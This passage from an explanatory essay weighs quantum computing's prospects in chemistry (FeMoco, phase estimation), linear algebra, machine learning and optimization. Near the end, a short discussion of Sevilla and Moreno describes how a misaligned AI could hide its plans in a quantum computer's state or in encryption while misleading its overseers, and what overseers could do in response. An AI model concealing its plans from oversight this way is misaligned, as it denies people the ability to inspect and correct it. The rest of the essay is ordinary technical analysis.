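| 100 | 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁵⁸ |

The first row would take about 18 petabytes, roughly what the largest supercomputers hold in memory. No conceivable classical computer could store the second.

Chemists seldom need to account for every possible arrangement of a molecule's electrons, because in many molecules a few arrangements dominate. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, found that a single arrangement accounts for 82 to 90% of the probability in a group of ruthenium catalysts, including one modeled with 150 orbitals. The exponential number of arrangements limits exact methods, but chemists disagree about how often approximate methods fail.

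### Time evolution

The input to a simulation is the Hamiltonian, H, a matrix that describes the system's energy. For a molecule, it includes the motion of the electrons, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another. The full matrix is exponentially large, but it can be written compactly as a sum of terms that each move one or two electrons between orbitals. The number of terms grows only as about N⁴, where N is the number of orbitals.

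A system that starts in the state |ψ⟩ is in the state e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩ after time t, in suitable units. To carry this out with gates, split H into parts that are easy to handle separately. With two parts, A and B, the computer alternates between them in r short steps:

e^(−iHt) ≈ (e^(−iAt/r) e^(−iBt/r))ʳ

The two sides differ because the order in which A and B are applied matters. The error is proportional to t²/r, so doubling the number of steps r halves it. The number of gates grows polynomially with the size of the system and the simulated time.

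Classical computers probably cannot simulate the time evolution of every quantum system efficiently. For any quantum circuit, including Shor's algorithm, one can design a Hamiltonian whose evolution carries it out, so a fast classical method for all time evolution would eliminate every quantum speedup. This holds even when the starting state is simple, such as one arrangement of electrons. Particular systems may still be easy to simulate classically, especially over short times, before much entanglement has built up.

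Directly simulating a chemical reaction would usually take too long, even on a quantum computer, because electrons rearrange within about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds while many reactions take microseconds or longer. Chemists therefore calculate the energies of the stable arrangements of atoms along the way and of the barriers between them.

### Google's echo experiment

In 2025 Google used its Willow processor to measure how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The machine runs a circuit of random gates, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backward and then measures a different qubit. If the disturbance never affected that second qubit, the backward run restores it exactly. Averaging many runs gives a number called an out-of-time-order correlator. In the second-order version, the machine runs the circuit forward and backward twice, and contributions from many paths reinforce one another, an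 effect that classical programs have trouble reproducing.

*Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports Google's comparison of its Willow chip with the Frontier supercomputer on 65-qubit circuits. Each circuit took 2.1 hours on Willow and would take an estimated 3.2 years on Frontier, about 13,000 times as long.

Classical methods have since made progress only on the first-order version. A Monte Carlo method reproduced it for up to 40 qubits, and *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) predicts that the method will reach 95 qubits with realistic computing resources. In November 2026, *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC$^{(1)}$ in 1D* (2026) presented the first polynomial-time method with a guarantee, for random circuits on qubits in a line. Google's harder measurement used a two-dimensional grid. Tensor networks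 with belief propagation, which replace the full list of amplitudes with a network of small tables, could not feasibly simulate that measurement, as the title of the first paper indicates.

The claim was not refuted in its first year, but nobody has proved that second-order correlators are hard for classical computers to calculate. The circuits were also random and did not represent any material. Kammerlander and colleagues' compendium lists second-order correlators as its only Stage II problem in quantum simulation.

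### Phase estimation

To calculate an energy instead of an evolution, a quantum computer uses phase estimation. It takes a Hamiltonian and a trial state, which is a guess at the ground state, and returns one of the system's possible energies. Any trial state is a superposition of states with definite energies:

c₀|E₀⟩ + c₁|E₁⟩ + c₂|E₂⟩ + …

Here |E₀⟩ is the ground state. Evolution for a time t multiplies each |Eₖ⟩ by e^(−iEₖt), so its amplitude turns like a clock hand at a speed set by its energy. The computer reads off the speed in three steps:

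1. Put an extra register in an equal superposition of the numbers 0 to M − 1.
2. Let the trial state evolve for as many ticks of a fixed length as the number in the register.
3. Apply a quantum Fourier transform to the register and measure it.

The result is close to Eₖ with probability |cₖ|². Shor's algorithm is the same procedure with repeated multiplication in place of time evolution.

The chance of getting the ground-state energy is therefore |c₀|², the squared overlap between the trial state and the ground state. On average, this takes two runs if the squared overlap is one half and a million runs if it is one in a million. The overlap can fall quickly as systems grow. If a material consists of 100 separate units and the trial state has a squared overlap of 0.9 on each, the squared overlap for the whole material is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

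Greater precision also takes more computation. *Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians* (2026) counts 2ᴹ − 1 blocks of evolution for an energy with M bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. An extra decimal digit takes ten times as long, compared with a hundred times as long when averaging repeated measurements. The usual target is "chemical accuracy", an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 1.6 thousandths of a hartree, the atomic unit of energy.

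### Why ground states are hard in general

QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and the solution may itself be a quantum state. Alexei Kitaev proved that one of the hardest problems in QMA is deciding whether a Hamiltonian's ground-state energy is below a number a or above a slightly larger number b, given that one of these is true and that each term of the Hamiltonian involves only a few qubits. If the energy is below a, a quantum computer given the ground state can confirm this by measuring its energy, but finding the ground state is hard.

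Solving a logic puzzle is a special case of finding a ground state. If each violated condition in a formula adds one unit of energy, the lowest energy is 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A quantum computer that could find every ground state efficiently could therefore also solve NP-complete problems efficiently, which theorists do not expect of any machine. Phase estimation does not get around this, because nobody knows how to prepare a trial state that overlaps usefully with the ground state for a hard formula. Physical systems do not always reach their ground states either, and window glass stays for centuries in a disordered arrangement above its lowest energy.

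Real molecules may be much easier than these worst cases. Anshu, Haferkamp and colleagues (2025) give some support to this idea in *On the complexity of unique quantum witnesses and quantum approximate counting*. They studied systems in which small local disturbances connect each low-energy state to many others, as physicists expect in chaotic systems. The ground-energy problem for these systems belongs to UniqueQMA, a version of QMA in which only one state counts as a valid proof. They also found a quantum oracle relative to which UniqueQMA is weaker than QMA. This suggests that such systems are not the hardest ones, though they may still be hard.

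If molecules are easier than the worst case, though, they may be easier for classical computers as well. An exponential quantum advantage is possible only in the narrow case where a classical computer can find a good trial state but improving that state into a full solution is exponentially hard. Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and others looked for evidence of such cases in *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* (2023). Chan, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, recounts in Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) that they found no convincing evidence in chemically relevant problems. Their argument leaves room for polynomial speedups, which could still be valuable.

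### The falling cost of FeMoco

Much of this dispute has centered on FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and a carbon atom. It is the active site of nitrogenase, the enzyme with which some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (2016), which appeared in a journal the next year, Markus Reiher and others made the first detailed estimate of what a quantum computer would need to calculate its ground-state energy. They used a model with 54 orbitals. Most later work uses a model with 76, for reasons that turned out to matter. Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, list the Toffoli gates that successive methods require:

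| Year | Main change | 54 orbitals | 76 orbitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Time evolution in short steps | 50 trillion | |
| 2019 | Quantum walk | 95 billion | 120 billion |
| 2020 | Double factorization | 23 billion | 53 billion |
| 2020 | Tensor hypercontraction | 5.3 billion | 32 billion |
| 2024 | Double factorization with symmetry | 2.6 billion | |
| 2025 | Tensor hypercontraction with symmetry | | 4.3 billion |
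| 2025 | Spectrum amplification | 341 million | 999 million |

On the same hardware, running at 170 microseconds per gate, the smaller model would take about 270 years with the 2017 method and 16 hours with the 2025 method.

The largest single improvement came from replacing simulated time evolution, which needs very short steps to keep the error down, with the quantum walk of 2019. The walk is an operation whose phases φ encode the energies E exactly, through cos φ = E/λ, where λ is roughly the total size of all the terms in H. Phase estimation needs about (π/2) × λ/ε steps of the walk to reach an error of ε. The next three changes reduced λ and the work in each step. Two compress the long table of repulsions between electrons into products of smaller tables. The third adds terms to H that cancel out for states with the right number of electrons, which can halve λ without changing the answer.

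Spectrum amplification reduces the precision a measurement needs by estimating the square root of a small quantity instead of the quantity itself. Suppose the quantity is about 0.01 and has to be known to within 0.0001. Its square root is about 0.1 and only has to be known to within 0.0005, so the measurement can be five times coarser. Low and colleagues first use a classical computer to find a number slightly below the ground-state energy. They then write the Hamiltonian minus that number as a sum of squares, and the quantum computer estimates the square root of the small gap between the number and the ground-state energy.

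For the 76-orbital model, the effective λ is now 43.7 hartrees. Reaching an error of a thousandth of a hartree takes about 69,000 steps of 14,629 Toffoli gates each, or about a billion gates in total, as in the table. Fu and Shang (2026), in *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation*, used an AI coding agent to develop more efficient circuits for one kind of rotation. These cut the estimated runtime on the same hardware by about a further tenth, from 8.7 hours to 7.8. Low and colleagues' version of that machine has 4.5 million physical qubits. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives an estimate of 6,808 cat qubits and 23.6 hours for the 54-orbital model.

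Designers can also use fewer qubits by accepting more gates. According to *Quantum Simulation of First-Quantised Chemistry with a Sum-of-Squares Representation* (2026), the larger model needs from about 210 to 1,350 logical qubits, depending on how many extra gates the designer accepts.

All these figures leave out the preparation of the trial state, and most assume that it matches the ground state perfectly. Low and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a modest classical calculation often gives a squared overlap near 1 even when its energy still needs refinement. But Koh and colleagues found that in two models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, a standard classical method had settled on the wrong state, and its usual convergence test did not detect the error. In one model, the published energy was about 20 kilocalories per mole too high. A trial state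 built from the wrong solution had a squared overlap more than ten billion times smaller than one built from the right solution, so phase estimation would almost never have returned the correct energy.

### The classical calculation of FeMoco

Chan's group reported in 2019 that standard software could find the ground state of the 54-orbital model of FeMoco in a few hours on a laptop. The model's ground state has none of the unpaired electrons that make the real cluster difficult. *Quantum algorithms for scientific computing* (2023) was therefore wrong about this model when it described the proposed models of FeMoco as beyond the reach of classical methods. The well-known fall from 50 trillion gates to 340 million is a fair measure of progress in quantum algorithms, but solving this model never needed a quantum computer.

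Chan's group built the 76-orbital model to restore the difficulty, then announced a classical solution to that one too in January 2026. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the possible arrangements of the iron atoms' electrons. There are 35 patterns of spins pointing up and down, 18 ways to choose which iron atoms carry an extra electron, and 125 ways to place those electrons in orbitals, which makes 78,750 starting guesses. Quick calculations reduced these to 840, and slower, more accurate ones narrowed the list to three candidates whose energies are too close to tell apart.

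Two methods with different weaknesses produced estimates of the final energy. Coupled cluster theory starts from one arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections that move two, three or four electrons at a time. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) arranges the orbitals in a line and limits the entanglement between the two sides of each point in the line. The estimates were −22,140.4111 and −22,140.4101 hartrees, respectively, a difference of 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

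Both numbers are extrapolations. The lowest energy that DMRG reached directly was almost 9 kilocalories per mole higher, and no theory guarantees that the trend continues as assumed. Zhai and colleagues' more cautious estimate has an error of 1.25 kilocalories per mole, slightly more than chemical accuracy allows. The DMRG calculations took 2.8 million core-hours. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolation would take about 4 billion core-hours, or 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer if the calculation could use its full speed. Low and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer, which has not been built, would take 8.6 hours.

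The success came from chemical insight. Nitrogenase chemists had long pictured FeMoco as having many fairly simple states that compete for the lowest energy. Zhai and colleagues built on that picture, which their calculations support, and reduced the problem to ranking the states. The same insight would help a quantum computer, because their best simple state has an overlap of about 0.45 with the accurate state and would make a good trial state.

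James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist at Dartmouth College, told Quanta Magazine for *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) that 20 years of work can solve any single system, but the solution may not transfer to others. He expects the quantum advantage to lie in simulating how systems evolve over time. Chan's earlier commentary addresses the first point. His group's approach has worked on iron-sulfur clusters with two, four and now eight metal atoms, and FeMoco has more transition-metal atoms than any other known enzyme cofactor, so there is no larger known biological case on which the method might fail. Solid materials have no such size limit, but Chan notes that classical simulations of the two-dimensional Hubbard model, a standard model, do not yet show exponentially growing difficulty either.

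Koh and colleagues compared the costs of classical and quantum computing, assuming prices of 4 cents per hour for a classical processor core and $7,000 per hour for a quantum computer. The quantum price is about what customers pay to reserve one of IonQ's 36-qubit machines, though the calculations would need millions of qubits. Classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven molecules they tested. For FeMoco, the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 per hour, depending on how one extrapolates the classical work. Size was a poor guide to difficulty, since the break-even price was $170 per hour for an iron-sulfur cluster with 36 orbitals but 11 cents per hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100.

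### AI on ordinary hardware

Another approach to the same problem is the neural wavefunction, a neural network that takes an arrangement of electrons and returns its amplitude. Perhaps a few million adjustable weights then replace an exponentially long list of amplitudes. The training program samples arrangements, estimates the energy and changes the weights to lower it, which works because no state has less energy than the ground state. *Solving Schrödinger Equation with a Language Model* (2023) introduced QiankunNet, which generates arrangements one orbital at a time, much as a chatbot generates words.

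*Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) reports that QiankunNet came within about 0.0005 hartrees of a very accurate DMRG result on an iron-sulfur cluster with 20 orbitals. That error is about a third of the threshold for chemical accuracy, but older methods can also solve this molecule. In 2026, a team led by Honghui Shang combined QiankunNet with a Monte Carlo method and applied it to the 76-orbital FeMoco model. Koh and colleagues estimate that the run took 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes, or about 1.4 million core-hours.

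Learned force fields are neural networks trained on energies and forces from many earlier calculations. They predict the energy of a new arrangement of atoms in a tiny fraction of the time those calculations take, so chemists can simulate thousands of atoms over millions of steps. But a force field inherits the errors of its training data, which usually come from fast approximate methods that are unreliable for clusters such as FeMoco.

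Quantum computers could supply better data for force fields. If each energy calculation took 8.6 hours, one machine would complete about 1,000 a year, enough to check or correct a force field but far too few to train one from scratch. Current machines cannot do this yet. IBM reports a chemistry calculation in which one of its Heron processors exchanged data with the whole Fugaku supercomputer, which means that much of the work was still classical.

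A superintelligence would probably leave less for quantum hardware to do in ground-state chemistry. Researchers solved FeMoco by finding a way to turn chemists' picture of its electrons into an accurate classical calculation, and a superintelligence could do the same for other molecules without taking 20 years over each. Quantum hardware would keep two advantages. Given a good trial state, phase estimation comes with a known error, while a classical extrapolation can be wrong without warning, as the P450 results show. There is also good theoretical reason to expect that no general classical shortcut exists for simulating how strongly entangled systems evolve over long times.

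### What an accurate energy leaves open

The total energy of FeMoco is a good benchmark but, as Chan says, an artificial goal for chemistry, because chemists need differences between energies. The usual account of how nitrogenase works has eight intermediate steps, which nobody has confirmed, and the calculations so far cover only the resting state. Even an energy barrier known to chemical accuracy gives only a rough reaction rate, because an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted rate about fivefold at room temperature.

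Chan disputes the claim, common in popular accounts, that understanding nitrogenase would save much of the energy that factories now use to make fertilizer. Breaking nitrogen's triple bond takes a great deal of energy in any process, and bacteria arguably use more than a modern factory, contrary to the 2023 survey's description of the natural process as much more efficient. An engineered enzyme might still be useful for other reasons, but somebody would have to design and test it.

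Drug design has a similar gap. An accurate energy can show how tightly a given molecule binds to a given protein, but it does not identify which of countless possible molecules to try. Phase estimation helps with that search only by scoring each candidate more accurately. The energy also does not show whether the molecule reaches the right tissue, how fast the liver breaks it down or what else it binds to. These properties depend on thousands of interacting molecules, and researchers learn about them from cells, animals and patients.

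Predicting a laboratory measurement also requires knowing more than the ground state. Zhai and colleagues conclude that real samples of FeMoco probably contain a mixture of several spin patterns at room temperature, so an instrument would record an average over them. They also found that two common ways of judging which iron atoms have lost the most electrons ranked the atoms differently.

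## Linear algebra, machine learning and an AI's own training

A superintelligence would itself be a program, so a quantum computer might help it learn or think faster, whatever problem it was working on. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. In 2008 three researchers found a quantum algorithm that solves some matrix problems in exponentially fewer steps than any known classical method, and it inspired much of the hope for quantum machine learning. The speedup depends on conditions that ordinary data and neural networks seldom meet.

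### Solving equations with amplitudes

A linear system of N equations in N unknowns is written Ax = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients, x is the list of unknowns and b is the list of right-hand sides. Fitting a simple model to data by least squares means solving such a system.

The algorithm in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) relies on the eigenvectors of the matrix A, the directions in which A only multiplies a vector by a number, its eigenvalue λ. Dividing by λ in each of those directions undoes A.

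1. **Input state.** Store b in the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so that |b⟩ is the sum of bᵢ|i⟩. Thirty qubits are enough for a billion numbers.
2. **Phase estimation.** Let |b⟩ evolve as if A were the Hamiltonian of a physical system. Phase estimation, which reads off a molecule's energies, here writes the eigenvalue λ of each eigenvector into a second register, and the computer leaves that register unmeasured.
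3. **Inversion.** Rotate one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is C/λ, where C is a constant small enough to keep every amplitude below 1. Undo the phase estimation and measure the extra qubit. If the result is 0, start again.
4. **Output state.** If the result is 1, the part of the state along each eigenvector is now divided by its λ, and the register holds |x⟩, whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution.

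A system with two unknowns shows the arithmetic:

¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1

¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0

The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with λ = 1, and (1, −1), with λ = ½. The right-hand side (1, 0) is ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives ½(1, 1) + (1, −1), which equals the solution (3/2, −1/2). With C = ½, the extra qubit comes out 1 with probability 5/8. When it does, the output amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1. Measuring the output then gives the label "first unknown" nine times in ten and "second unknown" once in ten, but it doesn't reveal the value of either unknown or the minus sign.

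The running time is roughly

log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, ε is the error in the output state, and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical algorithm, takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps when all the eigenvalues are positive. For a trillion unknowns with s = 10, κ = 100 and an error of 1%, the formulas give about 4 billion quantum steps and 500 trillion classical ones. That is a ratio of about 100,000, roughly what the quantum computer would lose again if each of its steps took 170 microseconds and each classical step a nanosecond.

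*Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) later replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). The best current methods use the matrix roughly κ × log(1/ε) times, or about 460 times in this example, ignoring constant factors.

A classical program is unlikely to match this on every suitable system of equations, because Harrow and colleagues showed how to encode any quantum computation in such a system. They used the geometric series 1/(1 − r) = 1 + r + r² + …, replacing r with a slightly damped operation that performs the next gate of a circuit. The inverse of the resulting matrix adds together the circuit's states after one gate, two gates and so on. Sampling from the solution gives the circuit's final result at least a tenth of the time. A fast classical method for all such systems could therefore simulate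 every quantum computer.

### Four conditions

Kammerlander and colleagues list the requirements for an exponential speedup, which come down to four:

- **A sparse or structured matrix.** Each row must have few nonzero entries, and a short calculation must produce them, or the matrix must have some other pattern that a circuit can exploit.
- **A low condition number.** If κ grows as a power of N, the exponential advantage disappears. Some recent algorithms depend instead on an effective value for the particular system, which can be much smaller.
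- **Fast loading.** The computer must be able to prepare |b⟩ in a time that grows only as a power of log N.
- **A question that few measurements can answer.** Reading out all of x takes at least N runs, and by then the speedup is gone.

*New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives an example of a suitable question. Suppose every unknown is 1 or −1, and the question is what fraction are −1. Applying Hadamard gates to |x⟩ makes the amplitude of 00…0 equal to the average of all the unknowns. If 10% are −1, the average is 0.8 and the outcome 00…0 appears 64% of the time. A few hundred runs estimate this probability well, however large N is, but each extra digit of precision takes about a hundred times as many runs. A fraction of 90% would also give 64%, so telling the two cases apart takes an extra test.

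### Loading a billion numbers

Suppose b is a list of a billion measurements with no pattern. Each gate has only a few adjustable settings, so a circuit that prepares a billion arbitrary amplitudes needs about a billion gates. At 170 microseconds per gate, one after another, loading the list takes about two days. A classical processor can read the list in about a second, and can add or compare the numbers as it goes. The quantum algorithm that follows may need only thirty steps, but the total is still about a billion. Measurement destroys the state, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state in advance, so each run has to load everything again, and a hundred runs would take more than six months.

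Many proposals assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would hold the data and let the computer look up all the entries in superposition. The data would still have to be loaded once, but later runs could reuse it. The difficulty is keeping the memory free of errors. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves.

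### Tang's recommendation algorithm

Even with a QRAM, the best-known exponential speedup in machine learning did not last. It was for recommendation systems, such as an online shop that uses a table of m customers by n products to suggest products a customer will like. The task is feasible because tastes fall into a fairly small number of types, k. In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented a quantum algorithm that takes time polynomial in k and proportional to log(mn), while the best classical methods known took time polynomial in m and n. Ewin Tang matched it in July 2018 with an algorithm for ordinary computers, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) gives both running times in the same form.

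Tang's method uses the binary tree that Kerenidis and Prakash had designed for loading data. Its lowest level holds the squares of a row's entries, and each point above holds the sum of the two below it. For the row (2, 1, 2, 4), the squares are 4, 1, 4 and 16, the sums above them are 5 and 20, and the top is 25. A quantum computer uses these sums to set the rotations that prepare the row as a state. A classical program can instead walk down the tree at random, going right with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20. It reaches the last entry with probability 16/25, the same as the chance of measuring that entry in the quantum state.

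Such samples can replace much of what the quantum computer does. To estimate the overlap of two long vectors x and y, which is the sum of all the products xᵢyᵢ, the program samples positions i with probability proportional to xᵢ² and averages

(yᵢ / xᵢ) × (the sum of all the squares in x)

The number of samples needed depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the vectors. Similarly, a small random sample of rows and columns is enough to find the main types of taste. The exponential speedup had come from comparing a quantum computer that had the tree with classical programs that did not.

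Researchers call this "dequantization" and soon extended it to other tasks, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. These classical methods all depend on ρ, whose square is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix has a substantial effect. If ρ, the condition number and the required accuracy are all modest, no exponential quantum speedup remains.

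A polynomial speedup remains. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) that, at a fixed condition number and accuracy, solving the hardest dense linear systems takes about ρ⁴ classical queries, up to a logarithmic factor, but only about ρ quantum queries. The same gap holds for other tasks, including least squares and principal components. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main bound, and the four researchers, all at JPMorganChase, checked the proofs themselves. A quartic speedup is more encouraging than the quadratic speedups that error correction is likely to cancel.

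The count leaves out building the data structure. For a well-behaved matrix with a million rows and columns, ρ is at most about 1,000, so the worst case is about a thousand quantum queries against a trillion classical ones. But storing the matrix's trillion entries already takes a trillion steps. The speedup could help only if somebody stored the matrix once, in a QRAM with a trillion entries, and then asked many questions about it.

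Dequantization does not work for the sparse systems that Harrow and colleagues had in mind. The matrices in these systems can act strongly in nearly all N directions, which makes ρ enormous. The exponential speedup probably survives for such systems, provided that the matrix entries can be computed from a short rule.

### Springs, waves and other physical equations

Data from engineering and physics are more likely than customer records to follow short rules. For a network of masses joined by springs, the known exponential speedup requires the masses and spring constants to follow a pattern, as in a bridge whose cables all have one stiffness and whose road has another. A protein with an arbitrary sequence would not qualify, because its description is as long as the data.

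Most real networks also connect only nearby points, which shrinks the speedup. In D dimensions, a disturbance takes time proportional to N^(1/D) to cross a network of N points. The classical simulation updates all N points at every time step, while the number of quantum steps grows only with the crossing time. For a three-dimensional block of 10¹⁵ points, the formulas give about 10⁵ quantum steps and 10²⁰ classical ones, a quartic speedup. In two dimensions the speedup is cubic. Kammerlander and colleagues think a clear advantage would need more than 2⁵⁰ points, far more than any electrical grid has, though a simulation of sound or seismic waves might use that many. The result would also have to be a broad quantity, such as the share of the energy that ends up in one region, rather than the position of one mass.

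Quantum computers offer a similar speedup for linear differential equations, such as those that describe heat flow, but the running time is also proportional to the largest size the solution reaches divided by its final size. If friction or cooling shrinks the solution a millionfold, the quantum computer takes a million times longer.

### Learning with very little memory

Zhao and colleagues avoid the QRAM by aiming to save memory instead of time. In their method, quantum oracle sketching, the computer receives one random data item at a time, makes a small adjustment to its qubits and discards the item. Suppose the data are the values f(x), each 0 or 1, for a thousand possible x, and a million samples arrive. For each sample with f(x) = 1, the computer turns the amplitude of that |x⟩ by π/1,000 radians. Each x comes up about a thousand times, so the small turns add up to about π, which flips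 the amplitude's sign. The effect is nearly the same as one query to a stored copy of f.

With this method, a quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log N can classify data, find a principal component or estimate a property of a linear system's solution. Zhao and colleagues proved that no classical machine with memory of about N^0.99 can do the same in general from a similar number of samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays fixed, a classical machine with that much memory needs superpolynomially more samples. The proofs don't rely on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. The classical machine fails because each useful fact is spread over many samples, and it lacks the memory to keep the early samples until the later ones arrive.

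They also estimated the memory needed to sort film reviews into positive and negative and to analyze gene activity in blood cells. Based on classical simulations, they predicted that fewer than 60 logical qubits would do as well as the tested classical streaming methods with about 10,000 times as many stored numbers. The comparison leaves out methods tailored to each dataset. Six of the seven authors have positions at Google or Oratomic, which develop quantum computers.

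Memory rarely limits an AI developer at these sizes, since a billion numbers fit in about 8 gigabytes. The quantum method is also slow. An algorithm that makes Q queries to a dataset of N items needs about NQ²/ε samples to keep its error to ε, so a billion items, 100 queries and an error of 10% would require 10¹⁴ samples, or about 100,000 per item. At one sample per microsecond, that would take about three years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory for the whole dataset may well be faster. Their method is more promising for instruments such as particle colliders, which produce more data than anyone can store.

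Loading is not an obstacle when the data are already quantum states, as in an experiment on a material. A computer that can hold two copies of such a state and measure them together can learn some properties from far fewer copies. Kammerlander and colleagues give the example of correlations between pairs of electrons, where measuring one copy at a time takes a number of copies that grows as the square of the number of orbitals. Joint measurements avoid this growth. An AI that studied new materials could benefit, but text, images and computer code are not quantum states.

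### Training and running a neural network

These methods are poorly suited to the networks behind current AI systems. The training data have no short description, and a trained network is a list of arbitrary numbers, its weights. Reading a trillion weights out of a quantum state would take at least a trillion runs.

Each step of gradient descent also depends nonlinearly on the current weights, so training roughly follows a nonlinear differential equation. Quantum algorithms can handle weak nonlinearity, but Kammerlander and colleagues note that real problems often violate these algorithms' assumptions, and that nobody can expect an efficient method for nonlinear equations in general. A particular kind of network might have enough structure for a large speedup, but its designers would have to choose it for that reason and hope that it learned as well as other networks.

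One idea for helping a finished AI think is to use Grover's algorithm to search through possible answers, with the AI as the test that recognizes a good one. The quantum computer would have to run the whole network in every round of the search. A network that uses a trillion weights performs about two trillion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word. Even if each operation took only one Toffoli gate, and the gates ran one after another at 170 microseconds each, judging a single word would take about 11 years. Running many gates at once would shorten this, but classical chips also do their multiplications in parallel. Grover's algorithm makes more sense when a short program can test the answers, and an AI could send such searches to a quantum computer while doing its own thinking on ordinary chips.

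### Arguments linking quantum computers to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) mentions quantum computing only in a note, which adds "and maybe quantum computing" to the technologies worth considering in the longer term. Later writers have nevertheless credited him with linking superintelligence to quantum computing in the 1990s. The essay also mentions quantum transistors, but these are faster switches for ordinary bits. Bostrom dismisses as implausible the idea that the brain relies on quantum effects for thinking.

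Bostrom bases his case on operations per second. He estimated that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a classical supercomputer had passed the lower figure by 2005. Quantum computers are slow by this measure. If each Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds, a quantum computer would have to run about 17 billion of them at once to reach 10¹⁴ per second.

A more ambitious argument is that quantum computers will overcome the limits of ordinary computation and set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own designs. Opponents correctly reply that quantum computers cannot compute anything uncomputable and probably cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Some conclude that quantum computers therefore cannot contribute to superintelligence at all, but this does not follow. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence only has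 to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and nothing suggests that human brains compute uncomputable functions. A system could surpass them while staying well within these limits, and faster hardware of any kind might help it do so. A better reason for doubt is the time needed to load data into a quantum computer and read out the results. Another is that an agent learning by trial and error has to wait to see the effects of its actions, however quickly it can deliberate.

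In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) expect quantum computers to provide a "compute overhang", meaning extra computing power that makes known but impractical methods usable, but no new insight into how to design AI. They think problems that nobody has yet stated precisely are holding up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while quantum computers have only helped with problems that were already well defined. They therefore advise alignment researchers to treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up ordinary programs.

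Their conclusion is sounder than the black-box picture. Quantum hardware does not speed up ordinary programs in general, so the overhang would be limited to a few kinds of task. Quantum computing has also produced some insight into classical algorithms, as Tang's work had already shown. Neither correction makes quantum computing more relevant to alignment.

Sevilla and Moreno see possible exceptions in monitoring AI systems. Overseers cannot read a quantum computer's state while it runs without disturbing it, so a misaligned AI could hide its plans there and claim that it was using the computer only for the speedup. But if the AI's network has to run on classical chips, overseers can still inspect the network and everything it sends to and receives from the quantum computer. An AI could also hide its plans with ordinary encryption, although that would look more suspicious. Overseers with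 a quantum computer could also run checks that an AI without one could not anticipate.

They also leave open whether quantum simulations of materials could lead to better classical chips. Such chips would speed up AI training, and no training data would have to be loaded into a quantum computer. Developing them would require a material whose useful properties classical methods cannot predict, and then years of work to manufacture chips from it.

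## Combinatorial optimization by annealing, variational circuits and structured algorithms

Airlines assigning crews, delivery firms planning routes and engineers placing components on a chip must choose among an enormous number of combinations. These problems usually have short descriptions, so the time needed to load data, which undermines most quantum machine learning, matters less. Grover's algorithm can search the combinations with a quadratic speedup. Researchers have looked for larger gains in annealing machines, variational circuits and, more recently, algorithms that exploit rare mathematical structure.

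### A network as an energy function

Max-Cut is a standard test problem. Given a network, the task is to divide its points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Take four points A, B, C and D at the corners of a square, joined by the four sides and the diagonal AC. Give each point a value s of +1 or −1 according to its group, and define the energy

E = s_A s_B + s_B s_C + s_C s_D + s_D s_A + s_A s_C

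A link between the groups contributes −1 and any other link contributes +1. The total is E = 5 − 2 × (links cut), so the best cut has the lowest energy.

| Links cut | Energy | Assignments, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 8 |
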